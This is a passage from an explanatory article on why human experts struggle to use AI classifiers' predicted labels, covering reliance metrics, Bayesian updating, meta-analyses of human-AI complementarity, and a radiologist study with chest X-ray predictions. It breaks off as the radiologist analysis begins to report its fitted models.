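# Why Experts Struggle to Update Their Predictions from a Model's Predicted Label

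## The expert, the model's label and the final decision

Classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed list of categories, or labels. Examples include deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a loan applicant will repay. Machine-learning models trained on past cases now do much of this work well, but institutions in medicine, lending and criminal justice are often unwilling to let a model decide alone, for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Instead, they use it for decision support, where the model outputs a label and a human expert who has or could form her own view makes the final decision.

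If the expert and the model make different mistakes, the pair should be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it has been hard to achieve. Experts reject labels that would have corrected them and accept labels that mislead them, sometimes in the same session. Researchers have tried to explain why in a large and somewhat disorganized literature.

A dermatologist examines a mole and thinks it is benign, but the software labels it "melanoma". If those are the only two options, either she or the software is wrong, and she has to decide whether to keep her answer or switch. The model has given her a point prediction, which is a single label with no indication of how likely it is to be right in this case. A probability prediction, such as "70% likely to be melanoma", would give her more information. She could use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising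 a belief on new evidence, to work out how much to change her mind, but it requires a figure for the label's reliability, which she must supply herself if she has only the label.

Experimenters use two procedures to study how an expert responds to a model's label. In the sequential procedure, the expert answers, sees the label, and then confirms or revises the answer. In the concurrent procedure, the expert sees the case and the label together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the sequential procedure and four used the concurrent one (two used both). The sequential procedure is popular because it records the expert's unaided answer. Without that record, if a dermatologist's final answer is "melanoma", experimenters can't tell whether the label persuaded her or she already thought so.

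The record may have a drawback, since committing to an answer first can change how people treat the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked laypeople to estimate apartment prices with help from a model's numerical estimate. In two experiments, people who could see the model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large errors than people who saw only its output. In a third, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they were shown the model, and the difference disappeared. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who had already studied an apartment were more likely to notice what was odd about it.

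### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the label and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose the dermatologist diagnoses 100 lesions, each either benign or melanoma, using the sequential procedure. The counts below are invented.

| First answer | Model's label | Final answer | Lesions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Agreement, correctly kept |
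| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | She abandons a correct shared answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | She resists a wrong label |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | The label corrects her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | She abandons a wrong shared answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | A shared error survives |

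Over-reliance is accepting the model's label when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the label when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. The last row is hard to classify because the expert ends up with the model's wrong label, but she had already given that answer before she saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out all four rows in which the first answer and the label agree, because nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the model or on herself.

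From the remaining four rows they build two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right label in which the person ends up right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong label in which she stays right. For the dermatologist:

RAIR = 8 / (8 + 12) = 40%

RSR = 7 / (7 + 3) = 70%

The label raised her number of correct answers from 70 to 60 + 8 + 7 = 75. The model alone got 80, so the hospital would have done better on this batch by letting the model decide. If she had known exactly when to switch, she would have got 90.

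If she always keeps an answer she shares with the model, her final score is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR, with the rates written as fractions. She beats the model's score of 80 only if 2 × RAIR + RSR is greater than 2. Accepting every label gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so she would score exactly 80. At her RSR of 0.7, she would need to accept more than 65% of the labels that could correct her, but she accepts 40%.

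Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them saw only the model's label after giving a first answer. The model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its labels were wrong, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. In the label-only group, RAIR was about 30% and RSR was about 72%.

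Schemmer and colleagues interpret this as severe under-reliance combined with a good ability to reject wrong advice. The second part seems too generous. An RSR of 72% means that participants switched to wrong labels 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right ones (30%). Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before they saw the label to 53.9% after. The under-reliance is also open to question. In a choice between two options, a label that is wrong half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, so participants who mostly ignored it weren't making much of a mistake, even if they had no way of knowing how unreliable it was.

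### One record, several scores

Other researchers also use the two rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, applies them to laypeople choosing between the common cold, influenza and dengue. But the field has not settled on them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares only the final answer with the label, so an error shared by the first answer and the label counts as over-reliance. The other two sort all eight outcomes by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

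The choice matters more than it may seem. Here is the dermatologist's record scored in three ways. The first follows the traditional view, the second subtracts RSR and RAIR from 100%, and the third uses the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix.

| Divide by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels; all right labels | 13 of 20 = 65% | 12 of 80 = 15% |
| Only those wrong, or right, labels that contradict her first answer | 3 of 10 = 30% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
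| All cases of initial disagreement | 3 of 30 = 10% | 12 of 30 = 40% |

The same behavior makes her look gullible on the first line and stubborn on the second. A reported rate of "over-reliance" therefore means little unless one knows the denominator the researchers used.

Some common measures don't account for correctness. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports two of these, among other measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model's label. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the model's label. The dermatologist scores 81% on the first and 37% on the second, while someone who copied every label would score 100% on both.

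For numerical judgements, researchers often use weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from the first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that it is 1 for someone who adopts the model's figure and 0.5 for someone who averages the two. It is undefined when the first estimate already matches the model's. A person can move an apartment price estimate halfway towards the model's, but there is no diagnosis between "benign" and "melanoma", so with labels the measure can only be 0 or 1. The dermatologist may become much less sure that the mole is benign and still write "benign", and a measure based on labels would then record no movement.

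In 20 of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and in seven the "model" was simulated. Results on professionals are much scarcer, and a doctor with years of practice and a patient in the room may not treat a model's label the way a crowd worker treats one on a hotel review.

### The claim that experts struggle to update

Papers often state as background that people have trouble using a model's predicted label to update their own predictions. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) write that because a classifier's predictions are imperfect, decision support systems also have to make experts understand when and how to use those predictions to update their own, which "has been proven challenging". They use this difficulty to motivate an alternative in which the expert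 must choose from a short list of labels, called a prediction set, and never has to weigh a single label against her own view.

Their introduction makes the narrower point that it was still unclear how to guarantee that experts who use such systems never lower their own average accuracy. This is a weaker claim than saying that experts fail with these systems. The dermatologist had no guarantee, but the label still raised her score by five. Never lowering one's own accuracy is also a modest standard, because an expert can easily meet it while wasting most of what the model could have given her, as the dermatologist did. Much of the disagreement over whether experts "struggle" comes from comparing their results with different standards: their own unaided accuracy, the model's accuracy, or the best accuracy anyone could have reached using both the expert's judgment and the model's label.

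Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this point by citing, among other works, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) that is a fair guide to what was known at the time. It reviews the study designs in over 100 papers, with tasks that include predicting reoffending, reading chest X-rays, predicting who will want to date whom, and choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Lai and colleagues found no common framework for comparing results across these tasks or the kinds of help people received, and they described evaluation methods as still at an early stage. Their findings support the statement that nobody had a reliable recipe, but don't establish how often, or how badly, experts fail.

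### What 106 experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gave a better answer in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for experiments published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. They kept 74 papers from the 5,126 search results, covering 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

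Humans and AI together did clearly better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The invented dermatologist fits this pattern, because she does better with the software than without it, but worse than the software does alone.

The loss is concentrated in decision tasks like hers, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. For these tasks, the effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27. For creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was +0.19. The creation result was based on only 34 effect sizes and does not differ significantly from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Decision tasks supplied about 85% of the effect sizes and creation tasks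 about 10%, according to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024).

Whether people or the AI system performed better alone mattered more than the task. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI system outperformed people, the combination fell well short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy (73%) on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the model, which was still below the model's own accuracy. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the model.

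Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the model. This is a hypothesis, and inertia could produce part of the same contrast. If the dermatologist were instead right on 80 lesions alone and the model on 70, with 60 correct answers still shared and her RAIR and RSR still at 40% and 70%, she would finish with 78. That is two below the better of the pair, compared with five below before. Her judgement of the labels would be no better. She would still mostly stick to her own answers, but she would lose fewer correct answers by doing so because hers would more often be right. However, inertia alone can't lift anyone from 81% to 90%, because doing better than both the person and the model alone requires some ability to tell good labels from bad.

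These averages cover experiments that showed only a label and others that added a confidence level or an explanation, with participants who included doctors, students and crowd workers. None of these differences had a significant effect on the result. The results still varied enormously between experiments, and the factors that the meta-analysis examined account for only part of the variation. A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, points out that most of them did not tell participants how their decisions had turned out. A practising dermatologist, by contrast, eventually gets a biopsy result, at least for the moles she removes.

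The date range is also a limit, because it excludes everything before 2020, including decades of work on automation and statistical advice, and it excludes nearly all experiments with large language models. Within the range, results differed significantly by year of publication. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect in either direction.

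Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) extended their earlier count in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison. The pattern therefore also appears in newer systems, but the update covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers. Neither count includes experiments published after June 2023 in which a doctor sees the label from such a classifier.

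## What a correct update requires

Suppose the dermatologist is 80% sure that a mole is benign, and then the software labels it "melanoma". Bayes' rule gives the probability that she should now assign to melanoma:

P(melanoma | label) = P(label | melanoma) × P(melanoma) / P(label)

The same formula works for "benign". Dividing one by the other cancels P(label), the overall rate at which the software outputs this label, and leaves the rule in odds form:

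odds of melanoma after the label = odds before it × P(label | melanoma) / P(label | benign)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the software outputs "melanoma" for melanomas than for benign moles. If the software is right 85% of the time on both kinds of lesion, the ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Her odds were 4 to 1 on benign, or 1 to 4 on melanoma, so the new odds on melanoma are about 5.7/4 = 1.42. This is a probability of about 59%, so she should switch. The multiplication is valid only if the software's mistakes are independent of hers, so that it is no more likely to miss the melanomas she misses than the ones she catches.

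Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Her log-odds of melanoma start at −1.39, and adding the label's log-likelihood ratio of +1.73 brings them to about +0.35. Adding less than 1.73 underweights the label, which some researchers call automation neglect, and adding more overweights it. If the dermatologist adds only half the required amount, she ends at −0.52, or a 37% chance of melanoma, and wrongly keeps her original answer.

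With two labels and independent evidence, she can use a shortcut and switch to the software's label whenever it is more likely than she is to be right about this mole. This maximizes her accuracy. But in a clinic, missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole, so she would order a biopsy even when the probability of melanoma is well below 50%.

### What the bare label leaves out

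The software's 85% accuracy may be an average over very different lesions. Suppose five in seven lesions are easy and the software gets 95% of them right, while the rest are hard and it gets only 60% of those right. The dermatologist is still 80% sure that the mole is benign.

| Kind of lesion | Software's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of melanoma after the label | More likely answer |
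|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 85% | 5.7 | 59% | Melanoma |
| Easy | 95% | 19 | 83% | Melanoma |
| Hard | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | Benign |

The software shows "melanoma" in every row, but she should switch to its answer on an easy lesion and keep her own on a hard one. In a batch of 500 easy and 200 hard lesions, she gets 560 right on her own if she is right on 80% of each kind. The software gets 595 right, 475 of them easy and 120 hard. If she follows the software on the easy lesions and her own judgment on the hard ones, she gets 475 + 160 = 635 right.

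If she can't tell the two kinds apart and is equally sure of herself every time, the best she can do is copy the software on all 700. With two options and fixed reliabilities, the best rule is to follow the more reliable party in every disagreement, so the pair can't be more accurate than that party alone. Complementarity requires knowledge that varies from case to case, which her own confidence can supply. If the software were 85% accurate on every lesion but she were 95% sure of some diagnoses and 60% sure of others, she should keep the diagnoses she is 95% sure of and defer to the software on the rest.

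That only works if her confidence is accurate. If she is right on only 70% of the moles she feels 80% sure about, the chance of melanoma after a label with 85% reliability is 71%, not 59%. If she is right on 90% of them, the chance is 39% and she should keep her answer.

She also has to know how much she and the software rely on the same evidence. If the same blurry photograph led both to an error, the label partly repeats what she has already taken into account, and she should give it less weight than the likelihood ratio suggests.

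### Which classes the model confuses

Even a correct accuracy figure may not be enough to work out how much a label should change an expert's prediction. In a clinic where 90% of moles are benign, a program that labels every mole benign is 90% accurate, but its label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so shouldn't change anyone's prediction. The expert needs the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model outputs each label for each true class.

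With three or more classes, the same predicted label from two equally accurate models can require very different updates. Suppose the dermatologist thinks a lesion is 80% likely to be an ordinary mole, 15% likely to be a melanoma and 5% likely to be a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth. Models A and B each classify 80% of lesions in every class correctly, and both output "melanoma" for this lesion. A labels 18% of moles and 2% of keratoses "melanoma", while B labels 2% of moles and 18% of keratoses "melanoma". To update, she multiplies each of her probabilities by the rate at which the model outputs "melanoma" for that class, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

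| True class | Her belief | A's rate of "melanoma" | Belief after A's label | B's rate of "melanoma" | Belief after B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 80% | 18% | 54% | 2% | 11% |
| Melanoma | 15% | 80% | 45% | 80% | 83% |
| Keratosis | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 18% | 6% |

She should stay with "mole" if the label comes from model A and switch if it comes from model B, because B's mistakes mostly involve a class she had nearly ruled out.

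Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers used this calculation with the roles reversed in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021). Crowd workers supplied a bare label for each photograph, and a classifier supplied a probability for every class. A computer combined the two, so the experiment measured the accuracy possible with correct arithmetic, not how people update. On one ten-class set of photographs, the error rate was 4.62% for the people, 6.10% for the classifier and 2.85% for the combination. On noisy photographs with 16 classes, the corresponding rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%.

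Kerrigan and colleagues tried combining people's labels with only the classifier's labels, without its probabilities. The method failed to produce a useful combination on the ten-class photographs, and it worked on the noisy photographs only after they had fitted it to many examples with known answers. With the probabilities, as few as ten such examples were enough. The researchers also varied the classifier's confidence without changing its labels. Underconfidence moved the combination's error rate towards the people's, and overconfidence moved it towards the classifier's. Both error rates were higher than with calibrated probabilities, which match how often the classifier is right.

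### Why a label should not hurt on average

An expert who knows how reliable the label is can ignore it and be as accurate as before, so she has reason to switch only when switching makes her more likely to be right. Switching will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it won't make her less accurate on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formal version of this result, in which a decision-maker who knows how the truth, her own evidence and the AI's output vary together can't do worse with the AI than without it.

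If experts lose accuracy after seeing labels, and bad luck doesn't explain it, they have made some error in using them. The error need not be irrational, because a person can reason correctly from a mistaken belief about the labels' reliability and still lose accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues' participants lost a little accuracy, but they didn't know that half the labels were wrong. The argument assumes that the expert's own evidence stays the same. If the dermatologist examines moles less carefully because the software will examine them too, she may lose accuracy even if she combines the two opinions perfectly.

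### Too little reliance, in the wrong places

An expert can underuse a model and still be misled by it. In the batch of 700 lesions, the dermatologist and the software disagree on 203, 115 of them easy and 88 hard. Ideally, she would switch to the software's label on all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, or 57% of the disagreements.

Suppose instead that she distrusts the software and switches on only 67, or 33%. She turns to it mostly when a lesion looks strange, so 44 of the 67 are hard. At the accuracies above, switching on those 44 corrects 12 of her mistakes and spoils 32 of her right answers. Switching on the 23 easy ones corrects 19 mistakes and spoils four right answers. She ends up with 555 correct, five fewer than if she had never seen the labels. She switches far too rarely, but urging her to trust the software more would make things worse if she kept choosing the same kinds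 of lesion.

Underweighting alone would still have led her to the right answer on both kinds of lesion. If she could tell easy lesions from hard ones but added only half the correct log-likelihood ratio each time, she would put the chance of melanoma too low, at 52% on an easy lesion and 23% on a hard one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure these two problems separately, in response to a contradiction in the usual definitions. When people do better with a model than alone, but worse than the model, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet when researchers count the mistakes in such experiments, they often find that the main losses come from people accepting wrong labels, which suggests they followed it too much.

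Their framework defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the model's label. It compares four scores, shown here for the dermatologist's batch.

| Score | Definition | Correct out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always following the person and always following the model | 595 |
| Rational benchmark | The best choice between the two answers, given everything knowable about the case | 635 |
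| Mis-reliant benchmark | The best score possible at the person's actual reliance level | about 604 |
| Behavioral performance | What the person actually scored | 555 |

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 40 lesions, is the most that the pair could gain over its better member. Guo and colleagues express losses in units of this gap. Reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely, is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, or 31/40 = 0.78 for the dermatologist. Discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong lesions, is the mis-reliant benchmark minus her actual score, or 49/40 = 1.22.

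### Law-school questions with a model's help

One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the model would be about as accurate as people. Along with the model's answer, participants saw a confidence score and, in some conditions, an explanation.

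People with the model did better than either people alone or the model alone, but they still fell short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of this shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that people accepted the model's answers on the wrong questions. People also followed the model more often than was ideal, but this excess accounted for very little of the shortfall, so telling them to trust the model a little less would hardly have helped.

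In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) measure the shortfall with the same data. People alone got 58.2% of the LSAT questions right, the model got 65.0%, and people with the model got 69.3%. Someone who took the model's answer whenever it was right, and otherwise answered as an unaided person would, could expect to get 85.5%. People with the model therefore gained 4.3 percentage points over the model alone, or 21% of the possible 20.5. The model's help raised accuracy by 24.7 points on the 13 questions it got right and lowered accuracy by 14.2 points on the seven it got wrong.

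The standard is harsh because a person would need to know in advance which seven questions the model had got wrong, and nobody does. The main benchmark in the 2024 reanalysis is similarly generous about what a person could know, though Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a coarser benchmark that groups similar cases. They also had to infer what participants would have answered alone from a separate group, since nobody answered the same question both with and without the model. With only 20 questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that the advantage over the better of the two on LSAT questions in general could be anything from −2.1 to +9.9 points. The evidence for losses where the model was wrong is stronger, and these losses also appear in the experiment's two other tasks, which involved judging whether book and beer reviews were positive.

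The framework can also show that an experiment left little to gain. In Lai and Tan's study of laypeople spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained only slightly from combining their judgments. Failure to beat the model there is weak evidence of how well people use advice. In a third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, laypeople predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the model's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have helped people decide how often to follow the model, but not in which cases to follow it.

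In the later paper *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured what a model could add before studying how well people use it. They compared the best score possible from the person's decisions alone with the best score possible from those decisions plus the model's output. In an experiment with crowd workers, a model that added more by this measure also improved people's decisions more.

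### The limits of a fixed weight

An expert who doesn't know which cases suit the model might use a fixed policy, such as giving it half the weight every time. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) proved that no such policy can achieve complementarity. The proof divides cases into groups in which the expert and the model each have a constant average error. It assumes that the combined error in each group depends only on those two errors and lies between them. This rules out cases where the model's answer prompts the expert to think of a better one.

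Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if the person gives herself the same weight in every group, if both parties' errors are the same in every group, or if one party is at least as good as the other everywhere. Their example is a doctor who grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, she is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm is off by 0.50. The patients are split evenly between two groups.

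| Doctor's error (groups 1, 2) | Algorithm's error (groups 1, 2) | Weight on doctor (groups 1, 2) | Combined average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average weight on herself is 0.5 in every row. In the top row she trusts herself where she is worse, and the result is worse than she or the algorithm would achieve alone. In the middle and bottom rows she trusts herself where she is better, but she beats the algorithm only in the bottom row, where her strengths and the algorithm's differ enough.

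Donahue and colleagues also give the general condition. If H is the person's average error and A is the algorithm's, and the algorithm is at least as good on average, the combination beats both exactly when

(H − A) × average weight on the person < Cov(weight on the person, *d*)

Here *d* is how far the algorithm's error in a group exceeds its own average, minus the same figure for the person. The covariance on the right is high if she relies on herself more where the algorithm is unusually weak compared with her. If the two are equally good on average, the left side is zero and any tendency to do this is enough. If the algorithm is much better, someone who relies mostly on herself needs to be very good at choosing when to do so.

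When the person is better than the algorithm, the same condition applies, but the gap is reversed and the average weight on the algorithm replaces the weight on the person. Someone who mostly trusts herself can then meet this condition easily, which fits the contrast that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Donahue and colleagues proved that whenever the person and model together beat either alone (complementarity), at least one group does no better than with the person alone. In the bottom row of the table, the error for patients in group 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

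*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) bounds the possible gain by how well each party can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It also proves that no method of combining answers can produce a gain once the two parties' errors are too strongly correlated. In tests on two sets of photographs, the predicted accuracy of human-AI pairs correlated with their observed accuracy at 0.94 and 0.91.

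### No free lunch, even with probabilities

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the problem remains even when both parties report honest, accurate probabilities. They consider two or more parties who predict a yes-or-no outcome, and assume that everyone is calibrated, so that whatever a party calls 70% likely happens 70% of the time. A fixed, non-random rule turns the stated probabilities into a final answer, without information about how the parties' predictions relate to each other. The goal is to be right as often as possible.

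Here, a rule for combining predictions counts as reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the situation. This is a very weak requirement, but only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet it. Averaging the probabilities fails, and so does following whoever is more confident.

An invented example shows how the second of these can go wrong. The dermatologist is 90% sure that each of 110 moles is benign, and 99 of them are. The software gives 100 of the moles a 95% chance of being benign, and 95 are. It gives the other ten a 60% chance of being melanoma, and six are. Both are perfectly calibrated. The dermatologist is more confident on those ten moles, so the rule uses her answer and gets only four right. The rule gets 99 right in total, the same as she does, while the software gets 101. If a second batch of 110 is added with the roles swapped,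 the dermatologist and the software each get 200 of the 220 right alone, and the rule gets 198.

The dermatologist's 90% estimate was accurate over all 110 moles, but only 40% of the ten that the software flagged were benign. She can therefore be well calibrated overall without knowing how often she is right when the software disagrees.

The theorem doesn't contradict the argument that a label can't hurt a rational expert on average, because that argument assumes she knows how her judgements and the model's are related. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that each rule fails in some situation, but those situations may be rare. Showing the expert only a label doesn't avoid the problem, since a rule that uses only the model's label is also a rule that uses its probability and ignores the extra detail.

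Peng and colleagues show that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, but not one that is only 95% sure. One party could therefore make most of the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Otherwise, either the parties' predictions must be independent, or someone must learn from past cases how the two behave together. Nobody can guarantee independence when a person and a model look at the same case, and learning from past cases requires a record of both parties' answers and the true outcomes. The accuracy figure supplied with diagnostic software can't replace that record, because it doesn't show how often the software is right about the moles on which a particular dermatologist disagrees with it.

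## Radiologists given a model's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays, using an expert panel's judgments in place of the true outcomes. Sixty-eight of the radiologists judged the same patients both with and without a model's help, so the researchers could compare each change in judgment with the change Bayes' rule required.

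The radiologists saw predicted probabilities rather than labels. They had more information than a dermatologist who sees only the word "melanoma", but they still became no more accurate on average.

### How the experiment worked

The 324 cases came from old patient records at Stanford University's healthcare system. Each had a chest X-ray and a clinical history, which could include the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the history, the model's predictions, both or neither.

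The model was CheXpert, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the image and outputs a probability for each finding on a list. The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area of lung that may contain fluid, pus or blood, and cardiomediastinal abnormality is anything unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest. For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present. She also recommended for or against treatment or follow-up, unless she had ruled out the finding.

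A radiologist who judges the same patient with and without the predictions may remember the patient the second time. The researchers used three designs to deal with this.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, and no patient twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
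| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient without predictions, then again with them |

Design 1 avoids the memory problem but can't show how one radiologist revises her view of one patient. Design 2 can, if two weeks is long enough to forget the earlier prediction. It seems to have been, because radiologists moved towards a prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, but it can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of a second look.

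The radiologists in designs 1 and 3 came from companies that read X-rays remotely for US healthcare providers, and those in design 2 came from VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% of participants had used AI tools in radiology before. Their training consisted of written instructions, a video, figures on the model's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with the model's predictions. Before starting, they had to correctly answer questions that checked, among other things, that they knew what a prediction of 80% meant and that the model didn't use the clinical history. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the model was inaccurate. Confusion about the numbers and open distrust of the model are therefore unlikely to explain much of how the radiologists responded to the predictions.

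The researchers also needed correct answers. Most chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect have the finding. So the researchers asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the patients' histories. They counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

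### A better model and no better diagnoses

The researchers compared the model with the radiologists using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the finding is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so a radiologist whose estimates are all too high can still have a high AUC.

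The model's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the radiologists' reports with the model's predictions raised the AUC to 0.88, which would beat 86% of them. The radiologists therefore knew things that the model's output didn't reflect.

Seeing the model's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to the model's, but not detectably closer to the panel's verdict. Without the predictions, their probabilities differed from the model's by 21 percentage points on average, and seeing the predictions cut that gap by 18.3%. With the panel's verdict scored as 0% or 100%, the radiologists' average error was 22.6 points when they had neither the predictions nor the clinical history. The predictions raised this error by 0.3 points, which was not a detectable effect (standard error 0.4), while the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4.0%.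 Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

The average effect combines gains on some cases with losses on others. Seeing the model's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the chance of a finding below 20%. Predictions in the middle of the range made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Very few cases had predictions above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to predictions that high.

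In designs 2 and 3, the researchers could also sort cases by what the radiologist had thought without help. The predictions made radiologists' estimates more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that the finding was absent.

If the radiologists had ignored the model, their average gain would still have been zero, but they would have avoided the losses in the middle range. Those losses rule out correct updating, though Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the model.

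### Two weights and an overlap

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, the researchers adapted an equation from the economist David Grether:

log-odds after seeing the prediction = *b* × log-likelihood ratio of the prediction + *d* × her own log-odds

Here *b* is the weight the radiologist gives to the model's evidence, and *d* is the weight she gives to her own. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. She underweights the model's evidence relative to her own if *b* is smaller than *d*, and overweights it if *b* is larger. If they are equal but below 1, she favours neither, and her probability estimate ends up too close to 50%.

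The model and the radiologist use the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. The log-likelihood ratio therefore has to measure only what the prediction adds. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap would use the ratio for the prediction alone, as if the prediction were based on different evidence about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a general form of correlation neglect.

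The researchers took the radiologist's log-odds from her report without the model. To calculate what the prediction should have added, they used a machine-learning method to estimate how often the panel found the condition, given both her report and the prediction. They converted this estimate to log-odds and subtracted hers. For a radiologist who overlooks the overlap, they based the estimate on the prediction alone and subtracted the log-odds of the condition's overall frequency. A radiologist may judge the same X-ray differently on another day, so they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to keep this noise from distorting the weights.

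They then fitted the equation to 11,420 pairs of reports under three assumptions about how radiologists treat the overlap. The last column gives the J-statistic, which measures how badly each version conflicts with the data.

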